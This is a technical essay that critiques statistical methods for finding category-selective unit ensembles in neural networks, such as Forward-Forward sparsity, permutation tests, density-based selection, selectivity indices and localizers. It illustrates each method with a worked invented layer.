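The two orders of calculation can give opposite results. If 20 images of sandals each activated a different one of 20 units, equally strongly, each image would have a sparsity of 1 but the unit means would have a sparsity of 0. The mean rule would find no ensemble in such a layer, so sparsity calculated from the unit means is the better measure to use with it.

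*A Contrastive Symmetric Forward-Forward Algorithm (SFFA) for Continual Learning Tasks* (2024) develops a variant of Forward-Forward and cites the sparsity findings of Tosato and colleagues. It averages the Hoyer index over the individual images in each test set and also counts the units that hold more than 1% of a layer's total activation for an image. In networks trained with ordinary Forward-Forward, more than 30 units can exceed this threshold for a positive example.

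That count resembles a mean rule with the threshold expressed as a share of the total, but its strictness depends heavily on the width of the layer. In a layer of 784 units, 1% of the total is 7.84 times the average activation, which is a strict threshold. In the invented layer of 20 units, it is only a fifth of the average, and applying it to the unit means would select every unit, including the background ones.

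If *m* units in a layer are equally active and the rest are silent, *L*₁/*L*₂ is √*m*, and the sparsity *H* is at least 0.5 as long as √*m* is at most (√*n* + 1)/2. In a layer of 784 units, this allows up to 210 active units, a little over a quarter of the layer. More units can be active when activations are unequal, because a few very strong units can raise *H*. Even so, requiring *H* to be at least 0.5 excludes many layers that could have contained large ensembles, which partly explains the reported maximum of about 21%.

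The condition is also not far from what chance produces. In an untrained ReLU layer whose weighted totals are normally distributed around zero, about half of the units are silent for any given image, and with 784 units the sparsity for a single image is about 0.45. A layer that scores slightly above 0.5 on this measure is therefore only slightly sparser than an untrained one.

Tosato and colleagues apply the condition and treat BP as having no ensembles, so they compare ensemble sizes only for FF and BP/FF. Their sparsity figures don't quite follow the stated rule, though. They report an ensemble size for the third layer of FF on SVHN, which has a sparsity of 0.489, but none for the second layer of BP on SVHN, which has a sparsity of 0.524. They may, for example, have judged each network as a whole. But both exceptions sharpen the contrast between FF and BP, and the two sparsities are so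 close that it is hard to see why only one layer has ensembles.

BP raises another difficulty because the scale of its units is arbitrary. Suppose ten of 20 units in a BP layer are equally active and the others are silent, which gives a sparsity of 0.38. Multiplying one active unit's activations by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten raises the sparsity to 0.76 without changing the network's answers. This rescaling also affects the mean rule, which at factor 2 selects all ten active units before the change but only the rescaled one afterwards.

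This makes 0.5 a less meaningful threshold for BP than for FF, where the objective depends on the size of the activations. It doesn't show that BP's low sparsity is an accident. Training would have to give a few units very large scales to create false sparsity, or give the strongest units small scales to hide real sparsity, and there's no particular reason to expect either. Publishing the mean-rule ensembles for BP next to its sparsity would have let readers judge the comparison.

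### The permutation test

Tosato and colleagues then check whether the selected units' high means could have arisen by chance. They shuffle each row of the category matrix, which randomly reassigns each image's activations among the units. They do this 200 times and compare each selected unit's real mean with its means in the shuffled matrices. The *p*-value is essentially the share of shuffles in which the unit's mean is at least as high as its real one.

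Of the about 457,000 assignments of a unit to a category that were tested, only about 500 had a *p*-value above 0.05, and most of those were in the second layer of BP/FF on CIFAR-10.

This result is weaker support for the ensembles than it appears, because almost any unit that passes the mean rule will also pass this test. For each image, the shuffle gives every unit the activation of a randomly chosen unit. Over many images these draws average out, so every unit's shuffled mean ends up near the layer mean. The mean rule selects exactly the units whose real means are well above the layer mean.

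If *σ* is the typical standard deviation across units within one image, the shuffled means have a standard deviation of about *σ*/√*m* for *m* images. In a large layer with a sparsity of 0.5, *σ* is about 1.7 times the layer mean. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets have about 1,000 images per category, so the standard deviation of the shuffled means is about 5% of the layer mean. A unit that barely passes at factor 2 has a mean activation about 18 of these standard deviations above the layer mean.

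In a sparser layer, a unit is fewer standard deviations above the shuffled means, because a few very high activations make *σ* larger. With 784 units and a sparsity of 0.9, the same unit is about four standard deviations above them, which is still more than enough for it to be selected. Selection is likely to fail only when a layer is extremely sparse or when few images remain after misclassified ones are removed. Both conditions may hold in the second layer of BP/FF on CIFAR-10, though other explanations are possible.

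With only five images, the invented layer puts up more of a fight:

- A would need to receive one of the highest activations for all five sandals, which practically never happens in a shuffle, so it passes easily.
- B also passes, although it ignores three sandals.
- C has a *p*-value just over 0.05 and narrowly fails.
- D matches or exceeds its real mean in about a third of the shuffles, so it clearly fails.

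Now suppose there are 1,000 sandals and the same five response patterns repeat. Each unit has the same mean as before, and D still does not respond to four sandals out of five. But the standard deviation of the shuffled means falls from 0.105 to about 0.007, which puts D's mean of 0.16 more than four standard deviations above the layer mean of 0.128. D now passes comfortably because the larger sample makes the test more sensitive, even though D is no better at detecting sandals.

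A low *p*-value rules out the idea that the units of a layer are interchangeable, with each image's activations distributed among them at random. Few people would believe this of any network, because units have different weights and a unit that responds strongly to one sandal tends to respond strongly to similar ones. This is also true of an untrained network with fixed random weights, so units selected from it would generally pass the test too.

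With a small number of images, the test can detect a unit whose mean depends on one or two responses that happen to be high, as it does with D. It can't show that a unit responds to most of the images, or that the factor of 2 is a good threshold. It also can't show that a unit prefers sandals, because it doesn't involve the other categories. To test for a preference, a researcher would have to keep each unit's activations in its own column and shuffle the category labels of the images instead.

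## Selecting isolated units by density and count

The May 2023 version of *Emergent representations in networks trained with the Forward-Forward algorithm* also contains a method that looks for gaps between units, which Tosato and colleagues introduced for a category held out of training. This is Method 2 in what follows. It works on one layer and one category at a time:

1. Compute each unit's mean activation over the images.
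2. Count the units with a higher mean. This is the unit's higher-unit count, which is zero for the strongest unit.
3. Count the units whose means lie within a chosen radius *ε* of the unit's own mean, and divide by the width of that interval, 2*ε*. This is the unit's density.
4. Plot density against the higher-unit count, with one point per unit, and keep the units that lie isolated at the bottom left.

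A unit at the bottom left has few units above it and few units near it. Low density alone would not be enough, because it only shows that a unit is unusual. In a sigmoid layer, for example, most units could have means near 0.5. A unit with a mean of 0.02 would then be about as isolated as one with a mean of 0.98, but its high count would put it at the bottom right. (Such silent units resemble the "offsemble" of Hansel and Yuste. The diagram displays them, and the method ignores them.)

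Tosato and colleagues make the final selection by eye. They give no density or count threshold for calling a unit isolated, so two people can choose different ensembles from the same diagram.

### The invented layer

With a radius of 0.2, and counting only *other* units as neighbours, the invented layer gives these values:

| Unit | Mean | Other units within 0.2 | Density | Higher-unit count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
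| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.40 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| C | 0.30 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| D | 0.16 | 17 | 42.5 | 3 |
| Each background unit | 0.05 | 16 | 40 | 4 |

Three points, A, B and C, lie close to the bottom of the diagram, far below the rest, so most people would select them. D is only one step to the right of C, but its interval runs from −0.04 to 0.36 and includes all sixteen background units.

Method 2 selects B even though B doesn't respond to three of the five sandals. Both coordinates of the diagram come from the unit means, so Method 2 has the same weakness as the mean rule.

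### The edges of the scale

The preprint's sigmoid units can't have a mean above 1, so the part of A's interval (0.70 to 1.10) above 1 must be empty. Tosato and colleagues correct the density near 1 for this, which for A means dividing by 0.3, the width of the interval below 1, instead of 0.4. The correction changes nothing here because A has no neighbours.

They make no such correction at 0, where the same problem occurs. The part of a background unit's interval above zero is only 0.25 wide. Dividing by the width above zero would raise the density of the background units from 40 to 64 and D's from 42.5 to 47. Without the correction, D has a slightly higher density than the sixteen background units, even though their means are identical. This is odd but harmless, because neither D nor the background units are near the bottom left.

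Correcting the density only at the upper end of the range could distort the selection in a layer with many active units. Suppose ten units have a mean of 0.90 and ten have a mean of 0.05. Each unit has nine neighbours within 0.2, but the active units get a density of 9/0.3 = 30 and the quiet ones 9/0.4 = 22.5. The active units then look more crowded than the quiet ones, and nothing appears at the bottom left of the plot. With a correction at both ends, the quiet units would have a density of 9/0.25 = 36.

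Even then, the active units would not be clearly isolated, because they add to each other's density. Ten strong units in a layer of 784 would be easy to spot, since their density of 30 would be far below the density of about 1,900 for the other 774. Method 2 is therefore suited to finding small ensembles but can miss large ones.

Tosato and colleagues also don't specify whether a unit counts as its own neighbour. If it does, most densities rise by the same amount, 2.5 at this radius. The increase is larger for means near 1 because the correction divides by a smaller width. A lone unit with a mean of exactly 1 would get a density of 5, twice that of a lone unit in the middle of the scale, so the strongest possible response would look slightly less isolated, though this matters little in a wide layer.

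### The radius acts as a threshold

Changing the radius changes the ensemble:

| Radius *ε* | Density of A, B, C, D and background | Ensemble | Background mean plus *ε* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 150 | A, B, C, D | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0, 2.5, 5, 42.5, 40 | A, B, C | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0, 3.3, 30, 30, 28.3 | A, B | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0, 22.5, 22.5, 22.5, 22.5 | A | 0.45 |

The values in the second-to-last column follow from those in the last. A unit's density jumps when its interval becomes wide enough to include the sixteen background units with a mean of 0.05, so it stays low only if the unit's mean is more than the radius *ε* above theirs. At a radius of 0.2, the method therefore selects the units with a mean above 0.25, just as an ordinary cutoff would. D drops out when the radius reaches 0.11, C at 0.25, B at 0.35 and A at 0.85.

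In a real layer the quiet units don't all have the same mean, so the cutoff is blurred, but it still lies roughly *ε* above the highest means among the bulk of those units. The choice of radius therefore largely determines where the ensemble ends, even though Method 2 appears to find that boundary from the data. An ensemble size reported without its radius is hard to interpret.

One advantage of this cutoff over the quantile and mean rules is that it doesn't depend on the number of idle units. With 48 background units instead of 16, D's density rises to 122.5, while the densities of A, B and C don't change. With only four, D's density is 12.5 and C's is still 5. The gap is then harder to see, but the same three units have the lowest densities.

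The disadvantage is that the effect of a fixed radius depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation in the invented layer were half as large, a radius of 0.2 would have the same effect as 0.4 does now, and only A would remain. The sigmoid keeps activations in every layer between 0 and 1, but layers can still use different parts of that range. ReLU activations have no upper limit, so anyone applying Method 2 to them would have to set the radius relative to the layer's activations and drop the correction near 1.

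### Layers without a gap

Both coordinates depend only on the list of unit means, so the diagram contains no information beyond the sorted list. The higher-unit count is a unit's rank in that list, starting from zero. In the invented layer, the largest gap in the list is between A and B, which is a fair argument for an ensemble containing only A.

Many layers may have no clear gap. If the *n* unit means again follow an exponential distribution, with average *m*, then about *n*e^(−*μ*/*m*) units have a mean above *μ*. For a small radius, the density at *μ* is about this higher-unit count divided by *m*, so the diagram is a straight line running down to the bottom left corner. A larger radius makes the line steeper but keeps it straight, except among units whose means are within *ε* of zero.

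Such a line has no natural cutoff, so people can circle the last three points or the last thirty, depending on how large an ensemble they expect. Points in a random sample of units from this distribution would also be unevenly spaced near the corner, where there are few of them, and people readily see groups in such spacing.

### What statisticians know about choosing the width

Method 2's density is a standard *kernel density estimate*, apart from a constant factor. This technique estimates how densely numbers are spread along a line by placing a small shape, the kernel, on each number and adding the shapes up. Statisticians usually credit Emanuel Parzen and Murray Rosenblatt with inventing it independently. Here the kernel is a box of width 2*ε* and height 1/(2*ε*). The standard estimate also divides the sum by the number of units, so that the total area is 1.

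A wide box blurs the curve, and a narrow one contains so few units that the estimate jumps around. If *f* is the true density curve and *f*″ its curvature, the blurring causes an error of about *ε*²*f*″/6, while the random variation has a variance of about *f*/(2*nε*). Balancing the two over the whole curve gives a best radius that shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/5). If the curve is normal with standard deviation *σ*, the radius is

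*ε* ≈ 1.84 *σ n*^(−1/5)

The unit means of the invented layer have a standard deviation of 0.20, and 20^(−1/5) is 0.55, so the formula gives a radius of about 0.20. This matches the first radius tried above, but only by coincidence, because the means are far from normally distributed. Sixteen are identical, four lie apart from them, and A alone accounts for most of the standard deviation.

Other rules avoid that sensitivity to extremes. The Freedman–Diaconis rule for histogram bar widths, for example, uses the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles instead of the standard deviation. In the invented layer both percentiles are 0.05, so the recommended width is zero. A radius close to zero puts D back in the ensemble.

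These rules also minimise the error of the whole curve, much of which comes from the crowded part, whereas Method 2 depends on the estimate in the sparse part, where the strong units are. The recommended radius shrinks as *n* grows, so a layer of 784 units with the same spread of means as the invented layer would get a radius about half as large. The effective cutoff would also fall, and weaker units would enter the ensemble merely because the layer was wider.

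The kernel width can also vary, with wide kernels where data are sparse and narrow ones where they are dense. A simple version measures the distance from each unit to its third-nearest neighbour. The distances are 0.74 for A, 0.35 for B, 0.25 for C, 0.11 for D and zero for the background units. This order is sensible, and the method requires no radius, but the result depends on which neighbour is used. With the nearest neighbour, the distance is 0.11 for D and 0.10 for B and C, so D would look more isolated than B or C.

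### The resemblance to density-peak clustering

The diagram resembles the *decision graph* used in density-peak clustering, which Rodriguez and Laio (2014) proposed in *Clustering by fast search and find of density peaks*. Each point has a density *ρ*, the number of points closer than a cutoff distance *d*c (which corresponds to *ε*), and a distance *δ* to the nearest point with a higher density. For the densest point, *δ* is the distance to the point farthest from it. The decision graph plots *δ* against *ρ*, and cluster centres appear as points with a large *δ* and a fairly high density. Every other point joins the same cluster as its nearest denser neighbour.

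The preprint doesn't cite this work, although its acknowledgements thank an Alex Rodriguez, who is probably the same person. The two methods select nearly opposite things, since cluster centres have many close neighbours and Method 2 selects units with few. Rodriguez and Laio's plot does show isolated points, with a large *δ* and a low density, but they treat these as outliers. Their first example, a set of 28 points on a plane, has three.

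The second coordinate also differs. In Method 2, "higher" refers to a unit's mean activation, and the coordinate is a count. In the decision graph, "higher" refers to density, and the coordinate is a distance. The invented layer shows what this changes. With *d*c = 0.2, the decision graph has these values:

| Unit | Density *ρ* | Distance *δ* |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 | 0.10 |
| C | 2 | 0.14 |
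| D | 17 | 0.74 |
| Each background unit | 16 | 0.11 |

Only A is an outlier. B is close to the denser C, and C is close to the much denser D, so both join the main cluster. D becomes the cluster's centre because the sixteen background units and C are all near it.

At *d*c = 0.05, the distance *δ* is more useful than the higher-unit count. A, B, C and D have no neighbours, and their distances from the crowd are 0.85, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.11, so A stands out far more than D. Their higher-unit counts are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which give only their order.

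Rodriguez and Laio expect their algorithm's results to be robust to the choice of *d*c for large data sets, because the algorithm depends only on how points rank by density. They found consistent results when they varied *d*c on 4,000 artificial points. (Their formula, taken literally, counts each point as its own neighbour, but this doesn't change the ranking.) This robustness doesn't extend to Method 2. Gaining or losing one neighbour hardly affects a cluster centre, which has many, but the units that Method 2 selects have at most two, so the outcome depends on whether the interval reaches the values where most units lie.

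Their rule of thumb doesn't transfer well either. It sets *d*c so that points have on average 1 to 2% of the data set as neighbours, which would be 8 to 16 units in a layer of 784. If nearly all of those units fall within a narrow range, the radius must be only a small fraction of that range, and almost any unit outside it will look isolated. The invented layer can't satisfy the rule, because even at the smallest radius the identical background units bring the average to 12 neighbours, or 60% of the layer.

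Rodriguez and Laio warn that random errors in the density are large in small data sets. Choosing centres by eye was difficult in their test on 100 photographs of ten people's faces, because the decision graph had several peaks but no clear number of them. They then plotted the product *ρδ* in decreasing order, saw that it rose unusually fast from the ninth rank up to the first, and chose nine centres. Seven of the ten people each had their own cluster, and an eighth was split between two.

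The later paper *Density-based Clustering using Automatic Density Peak Detection* criticises this step because people have to pick the centres from the decision graph by hand. Recording the choice as numerical thresholds lets others reproduce the result, though it doesn't make the result correct. According to Ecosyste.ms, the densityClust package accepts thresholds for density and distance, and lets users click on the plot if they give neither. Its example uses measurements of three iris species, and with both thresholds set to 2 it finds only two clusters, because two of the species overlap.

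Method 2 could do the same with a statement such as "density at most 10 and higher-unit count at most 2". A list of the radii at which the ensemble changes would be better still. For the invented layer, that list would be 0.11, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.85. The long interval from 0.35 to 0.85, in which only A is selected, is more informative than any single diagram. *RECOME* (2016) describes another density-based clustering method and shows that its results also change in steps as its main parameter varies. It includes an algorithm that finds the few values at which the results change.

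### Density in a map of image features

Research on face recognition also uses density, but the points are images instead of units. For each unit, researchers look for a region of *high* density. *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this technique to neurons recorded in patients with epilepsy, who looked at 500 photographs of 50 celebrities.

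They first ran the photographs through a face-recognition network and used the activations in one of its layers to arrange the faces on a two-dimensional map, with similar faces close together. For each neuron, they weighted every face on the map by the neuron's response to it, then smoothed the result with a Gaussian kernel whose size was 0.2 times the range of the map. A peak in the smoothed map marks a kind of face that the neuron responds to strongly.

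A peak could also arise because many faces happen to lie in one place. To control for this, Cao and colleagues kept the faces in place, shuffled the responses among them 1,000 times, and looked for places where the real map was higher than the shuffled ones (*p* < 0.01). The significant area had to cover more than 2.5% of the usable map, which excluded the edges and corners that contained no faces because false positives were likely there.

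This procedure uses a shuffle to test whether a neuron responds differently to different faces, which Method 2 can't do. A neuron that fires equally for every face will normally fail, however active it is. The test also needs no category labels, so a neuron can pass by responding to a group of similar-looking people even if no one had thought of them as a category.

The kernel width is also a free choice here, but Cao and colleagues checked its effect. The number of selected neurons stayed stable as they varied the width, and dropped only at extreme values. This is good evidence that the number doesn't depend much on the width, but different widths could still select different neurons. For a second set of photographs, which were spread more thinly over the map, they enlarged the kernel to 0.3 times the range and lowered the minimum area to 1.6%.

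They also estimated how many neurons would pass by chance, using maps built from a network with random activations. Six of the later layers exceeded this estimate, with between 114 and 166 of the 1,577 neurons (7 to 11%) passing in each. These shares are modest, given that Cao and colleagues used 5% as their cutoff for the whole population, and they would be hard to interpret without the estimate of chance.

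In *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) applied the same test to units in two late layers of the face-recognition network. Among the units that responded to several people, 24.9% in one layer and 36.5% in the next responded to people who were neighbours on the map. Such a unit's region typically covered 5 to 6% of the map. The paper gives the minimum area as 0.23 of all the pixels, which can't be right because it is about four times the size of those regions. It is probably a misprint for 0.023, which would be close to the 2.5% used for the human neurons.

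The result is also less surprising in the network than in the brain. Cao and colleagues built their map without any information from the neurons they were testing, whereas Wang and colleagues built each map from the activations of the same layer whose units they tested. Faces are close together on such a map when they activate the layer in similar ways, so units in the layer will tend to respond to neighbouring faces almost by construction. One unit among 4,096 has little influence on the map, but many units with similar responses have a lot. Shuffling a unit's responses doesn't correct for this, because the map stays the same. A fairer test would be to build the map from a different network, or to build it from half of the layer's units and test the other half, although units that respond similarly to units in the first half would still have an advantage.

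## Comparing each unit's response across categories

To find out whether a unit prefers sandals, we also need its responses to the other nine FashionMNIST categories. Suppose each category has five images, and each unit of the invented layer responds the same way to all nine. Unit A averages 0.88 on each and unit C averages 0.05, both with the same spread as for sandals. The background units stay at 0.05, and B and D output zero.

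For coats, the mean rule at factor 2 then has a cutoff of 0.165, and A is the only unit above it. The same is true for the other nine categories, so A is in all ten ensembles. Method 1 at a quantile of 0.95 also selects A for all ten categories, since A's median for the other categories is 0.88 too.

### Indices built from two means

The usual remedy is an index that compares a unit's mean activation for one category, *μ*₁, with its mean for everything else, *μ*₂:

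index = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)/(*μ*₁ + *μ*₂)

The index is (0.90 − 0.88)/(0.90 + 0.88) = 0.01 for A and (0.30 − 0.05)/(0.30 + 0.05) = 0.71 for C. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by ten does not change its index, so the index avoids the scale problem in BP.

Morcos and colleagues introduced this version in 2018. Leavitt and Morcos (2021), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, call it the class selectivity index. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, call it class-conditional mean activity selectivity, or CCMAS. Both take *μ*₁ from the category with the highest mean, so a ReLU unit scores between 0 and 1. They define *μ*₂ slightly differently. Gale and colleagues define it as an average over images, and Leavitt and Morcos define it as a mean response to the remaining classes. If that mean gives each class equal weight, the two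 scores differ when categories have unequal numbers of images, as they usually do once misclassified images are removed.

A high index doesn't show that a unit has a single preferred category, because averaging over all the other categories can hide a strong response to one of them. If a unit's response is 1 for *k* of the ten categories and 0 for the rest, its index is (10 − *k*)/(8 + *k*). A unit that responds equally to two categories therefore scores 0.8, and one that responds equally to five scores 0.38. With 1,000 categories, a unit that responds equally to two of them scores 0.998.

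Leavitt and Morcos mention the opposite problem, that a unit with some information about many categories gets a low score. For example, a unit that responds to exactly half the categories scores low, even though its activation always halves the number of possible categories.

Raman and Hosoya (2020), who compare convolutional neural networks with face-processing areas of the macaque brain, apply the same formula to responses to faces and other objects, using 50 pictures of each. They count a unit as face-selective if its index is above 1/3. If the response to faces is *r* times the response to objects, the index is (*r* − 1)/(*r* + 1), which exceeds 1/3 exactly when the response to faces is more than twice the response to objects.

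Their face-selectivity index differs in that they first subtract the unit's response to a blank image, which can change whether a unit passes. If A gives 0.87 for a blank image, its responses above that baseline are 0.03 for sandals and 0.01 for everything else, so its index rises from 0.01 to 0.5 and it passes. This may be reasonable, because the biases in the next layer can cancel a constant 0.87 and leave only the variation. But A's response varies more from one sandal to the next than its average response differs between sandals and coats.

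Subtracting a baseline can also make responses negative. Raman and Hosoya set the index to 1 if only the object response is negative and to −1 if only the face response is negative. They give no rule for when both are negative, and the formula then gives the wrong sign. For example, a unit that responds at −0.3 to faces and −0.1 to objects scores 0.5, although faces suppress it more than objects do.

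They also warn that units in the lowest layers may pass because of the image statistics of faces, such as the prominence of the eyes. A detector for dark blobs could easily respond twice as strongly to frontal portraits as to assorted objects. No index can correct for this, because the cause is the choice of pictures.

### Measures that use the individual images

Two means contain no information about how reliably a unit responds. B and D give zero for every other category, so both have a perfect index of 1, though D responds to only one sandal. The measure *d*′ takes the spread into account by dividing the difference between the means by the average spread of the two sets of responses. Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, write it as

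*d*′ = |*μ*₁ − *μ*₂| / mean(*σ*₁, *σ*₂)

and compute it from 500 images each of faces, places and tools. They describe *σ* as the variance, but it should be the standard deviation. With variances, multiplying a unit's activations by ten would make its *d*′ ten times smaller.

The vertical bars discard the sign, so a unit can score as highly for faces when they silence it as when they activate it. This affects how Lu and colleagues measure clusters, because they assign each unit to the category with its highest *d*′. For example, a unit might have a mean response of 0 to faces and 1 to both places and tools, with the same small spread for each. Its response to faces differs from its mean response to the rest by 1, while the difference for places or tools is only 0.5. The unit is therefore assigned to the face group, even though it responds to everything except faces. Keeping the sign would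 prevent this.

Other measures depend only on the order of the images when ranked by a unit's activation. *Precision* is the share of a unit's most activating images that belong to one category. Gale and colleagues use the top 60, following earlier work that called a unit an object detector if its precision was above 0.75. Their dataset has 721,536 correctly classified photographs in 1,000 categories, or about 720 per category. A unit can therefore have a precision of 1 even if it responds to only about 8% of the images in its category.

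*Average precision* corrects for this by using the whole ranking. It computes the precision at each image of the category, going from the most to the least activating, and averages the results. Any category image ranked below images from outside the category therefore lowers the score. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) uses average precision to find units in language models that respond to sentences about a given psychological concept. It ranks the sentences by the weighted total *z* instead of the final activation, which avoids many ties at zero.

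Here are the results for the invented layer. The standard deviations use NumPy's default formula, and average precision counts tied images together.

| Unit | Mean, sandals | Mean, other categories | Index | *d*′ | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.40 | 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 8.8 | 1 |
| D | 0.16 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.28 |
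| Each background unit | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | undefined | 0.10 |

Unit C is clearly the best detector by the last two measures, but third by the index. All five of its sandal responses are higher than all of its other responses, which Gale and colleagues call *localist* selectivity. Any such unit has an average precision of 1, even if its lowest sandal response is 0.051 and its highest other response is 0.050. For a unit whose responses carry no information about the category, average precision is about the category's share of the images, here 10%, so scores from datasets with different proportions aren't comparable.

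Gale and colleagues measured units in AlexNet, an image classifier, and concluded that both precision and CCMAS give misleadingly high estimates of selectivity. The most selective units missed many images of their category, responded to many images from others, or both. To see how this can happen, suppose there are 1,000 categories with about 720 photographs each, and a unit gives 1 for 10% of lamp photographs and 0.1% of all others, and zero otherwise. Its means are 0.1 and 0.001, so its CCMAS is 0.98. But it responds to about 72 lamps and 720 other things, so it is a poor detector of lamps.

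They recommend measures from signal detection, such as *informedness*, which is the share of the category's images above a threshold minus the share of all other images above it. The lamp unit's informedness is only 0.099. When a category is rare, a unit can have high informedness even if most of the images that activate it are from other categories. For example, a unit that responds to every lamp and 1% of everything else has an informedness of 0.99, but only 9% of the images that activate it are lamps.

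Another approach uses how often a unit is active, regardless of how strongly. For each unit in an audio model, *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) computes the share of sounds in each class that produce a positive activation, then the entropy of these shares. The entropy is low when a unit is active for few classes. In the invented layer, B and D have an entropy of zero, the best possible. A, C and the background units have the maximum because their activations are always positive, so C's sixfold preference for sandals has no effect. The method then keeps only the units that are active most often for their class, which helps to remove units like D.

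### The localizer

Prince and colleagues use a procedure from brain imaging that avoids averaging over the other categories. The localizer compares the preferred category with each alternative separately. For faces, it works on one layer at a time as follows:

1. Record every unit's activation for the pictures of faces, bodies, scenes, objects, words and scrambled images.
2. For each unit, run a two-sample *t*-test of faces against bodies. Repeat this for each of the other four sets, which gives five tests per unit.
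3. For each of the five comparisons, set a cutoff that corrects for the number of units tested, and keep the units that respond significantly more to faces.
4. Take the intersection, that is, the units that pass all five comparisons.

The same procedure is repeated for bodies, scenes and words. The resulting sets of units can't overlap, because no unit can respond more to faces than to bodies and also more to bodies than to faces.

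A *t* value is the difference between two means divided by the estimated uncertainty of that difference. With *n* images per category and equal spreads, *t* is approximately *d*′ multiplied by √(*n*/2). With 288 images per category, even A would therefore pass, with a *t* of about 5.7.

The correction in step 3 is necessary because a layer has thousands of units. With 4,096 units and an ordinary 5% cutoff, one or two hundred could pass a single comparison by chance. Prince and colleagues control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the units that pass, at 5%. The usual method is to sort the *p*-values from smallest to largest and find the last one that is at most 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. All units up to that rank pass.

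However, the 5% applies to each comparison separately and may not hold for the intersection. Suppose 1,000 units pass faces against bodies, 50 of them falsely, and only 100 units pass all five comparisons. In the worst case, those 50 really do prefer faces to everything except bodies, and they all pass the other four comparisons and make up half of the final set. The intersection is better at removing units with no preferences at all, because they would have to pass all five comparisons by chance.

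In layer fc6 of the self-supervised network, 35.7% of the units passed the selectivity test for one of the four categories, compared with 14.6% in the same architecture with random, untrained weights. The untrained units that passed had a mean *t* of 6.6, against 13.4 after training, and their preferences did not carry over to a second set of pictures. They probably passed because the categories differ in simple ways, such as outline and texture, to which random filters also respond. Passing therefore shows that a unit responds differently to the two sets of pictures being compared, and the untrained network gives a useful estimate of how many units pass without any learning.

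Prince and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, requiring a unit's mean for faces to be at least twice its mean for each of the other sets. This is equivalent to an index of at least 1/3 in every comparison. A unit that responds only to two categories, and equally to both, fails this rule if both are among the sets, although it scored 0.8 on the class selectivity index for ten categories. The rule selected fewer units than the *t*-tests in some layers and more in others, but the units selected by each method had very similar average responses to new pictures.

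### More selective units, but less selective ones

The localizer counts selective units, while an index measures how selective they are, and the two can move in opposite directions. *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks* (Lu and Wang, 2025) compares ResNet-50, an image classifier, with a copy trained further to also produce a numerical summary of each image's caption. Both networks learned from the same images and classify them about equally well, with 76.1% accuracy.

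They split 144 pictures per category in half, ran the *t*-tests on one half at *p* < 0.05, and measured the selected units on the other. These are the shares of selective units in a late layer:

| Category | Vision only | With language |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 2.01% | 7.01% |
| Bodies | 1.27% | 5.34% |
| Places | 0.80% | 3.09% |
| Words | 1.23% | 6.32% |

The average selectivity index of the selected units was lower in the language-trained network, particularly in later layers. CLIP, which was trained on a large collection of images paired with text, showed the same pattern. Lu and Wang conclude that language broadens the tuning of individual units and spreads category information over more of them.

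This is plausible, but selection alone could produce part of the result. If language training made responses within a category more uniform, *t* would rise for every unit with a preference, and more units with small differences between their means would pass the threshold. The count would go up and the average index would go down, even if no unit's means had changed. Comparing the 2% of units with the strongest preference for faces in each network would separate the two explanations, because both groups would be the same size. Using separate images for selection and testing keeps chance high scores from inflating the index, but it doesn't prevent this selection effect.

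### Overlap between ensembles

In the published version of *Emergent representations in networks trained with the Forward-Forward algorithm*, Tosato and colleagues check whether the ensembles of different categories share units, rather than using a selectivity index. They measure the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared units divided by the number of units in at least one of the two ensembles. Two ensembles of 50 units each that share 15 contain 85 different units, so their Jaccard index is 15/85, or about 0.18.

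In the invented layer at factor 2, the sandal ensemble contains units A, B and C, and the other nine ensembles contain only A. The Jaccard index is 1/3 between sandals and coats and 1 between coats and bags, which shows that A is always active.

The check is only partial because membership is all or nothing. If the cutoff is 0.244 for both sandals and coats, a unit with means of 0.25 for sandals and 0.24 for coats belongs only to the sandal ensemble, even though its index is only 0.02. So the two ensembles can be disjoint even though this unit hardly distinguishes the categories. Conversely, a unit with means of 0.90 and 0.25 belongs to both ensembles, though it responds more than three times as strongly to sandals.

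On MNIST, the ensembles for different digits in the first layer of FF share no units. Each ensemble contains about 37 of the layer's 1,000 units on average. Two random sets of that size would share about 1.4 units on average, or about 60 over the 45 pairs of digits, so finding none is strong evidence that the ensembles depend on the digit.

Sparsity doesn't explain this. Tosato and colleagues also trained a BP network with an L1 penalty, which adds the size of the activations to the loss and so pushes most of them towards zero. Its first layer reached a sparsity of 0.971, compared with 0.922 for FF, yet every pair of digits shared units, whether or not they look alike. A layer can be very sparse because the same few units respond to everything or because each digit has its own few units, and averaging single-image sparsities doesn't distinguish between the two.

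The comparison has one serious confound, which is that FF's input includes label pixels and BP's does not. These pixels differ from digit to digit, so units that respond partly to them would help keep the ensembles separate.

### Is sharing a failure of selectivity?

In FashionMNIST, the ensembles of similar garments share units, most clearly those of pullovers, coats and shirts. In the first layer, an ensemble has about 50 units, so chance would give an overlap of two or three. The labels can't easily explain the sharing, because the label pixels for a pullover and a coat are no more alike than those for a pullover and a sandal.

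In some other layers, ensembles must share units. The ensembles in the second layer of FF on FashionMNIST contain 18.46% of the units on average, so the ten together add up to 185% of the layer, and the average unit belongs to almost two of them. Sharing is also unavoidable in the first two layers on CIFAR-10 and the second on SVHN. In these layers, only the pattern of overlap can be informative. Random ensembles that each contain 18.46% of the units would have a Jaccard index of about 0.10, which is a better reference point than zero.

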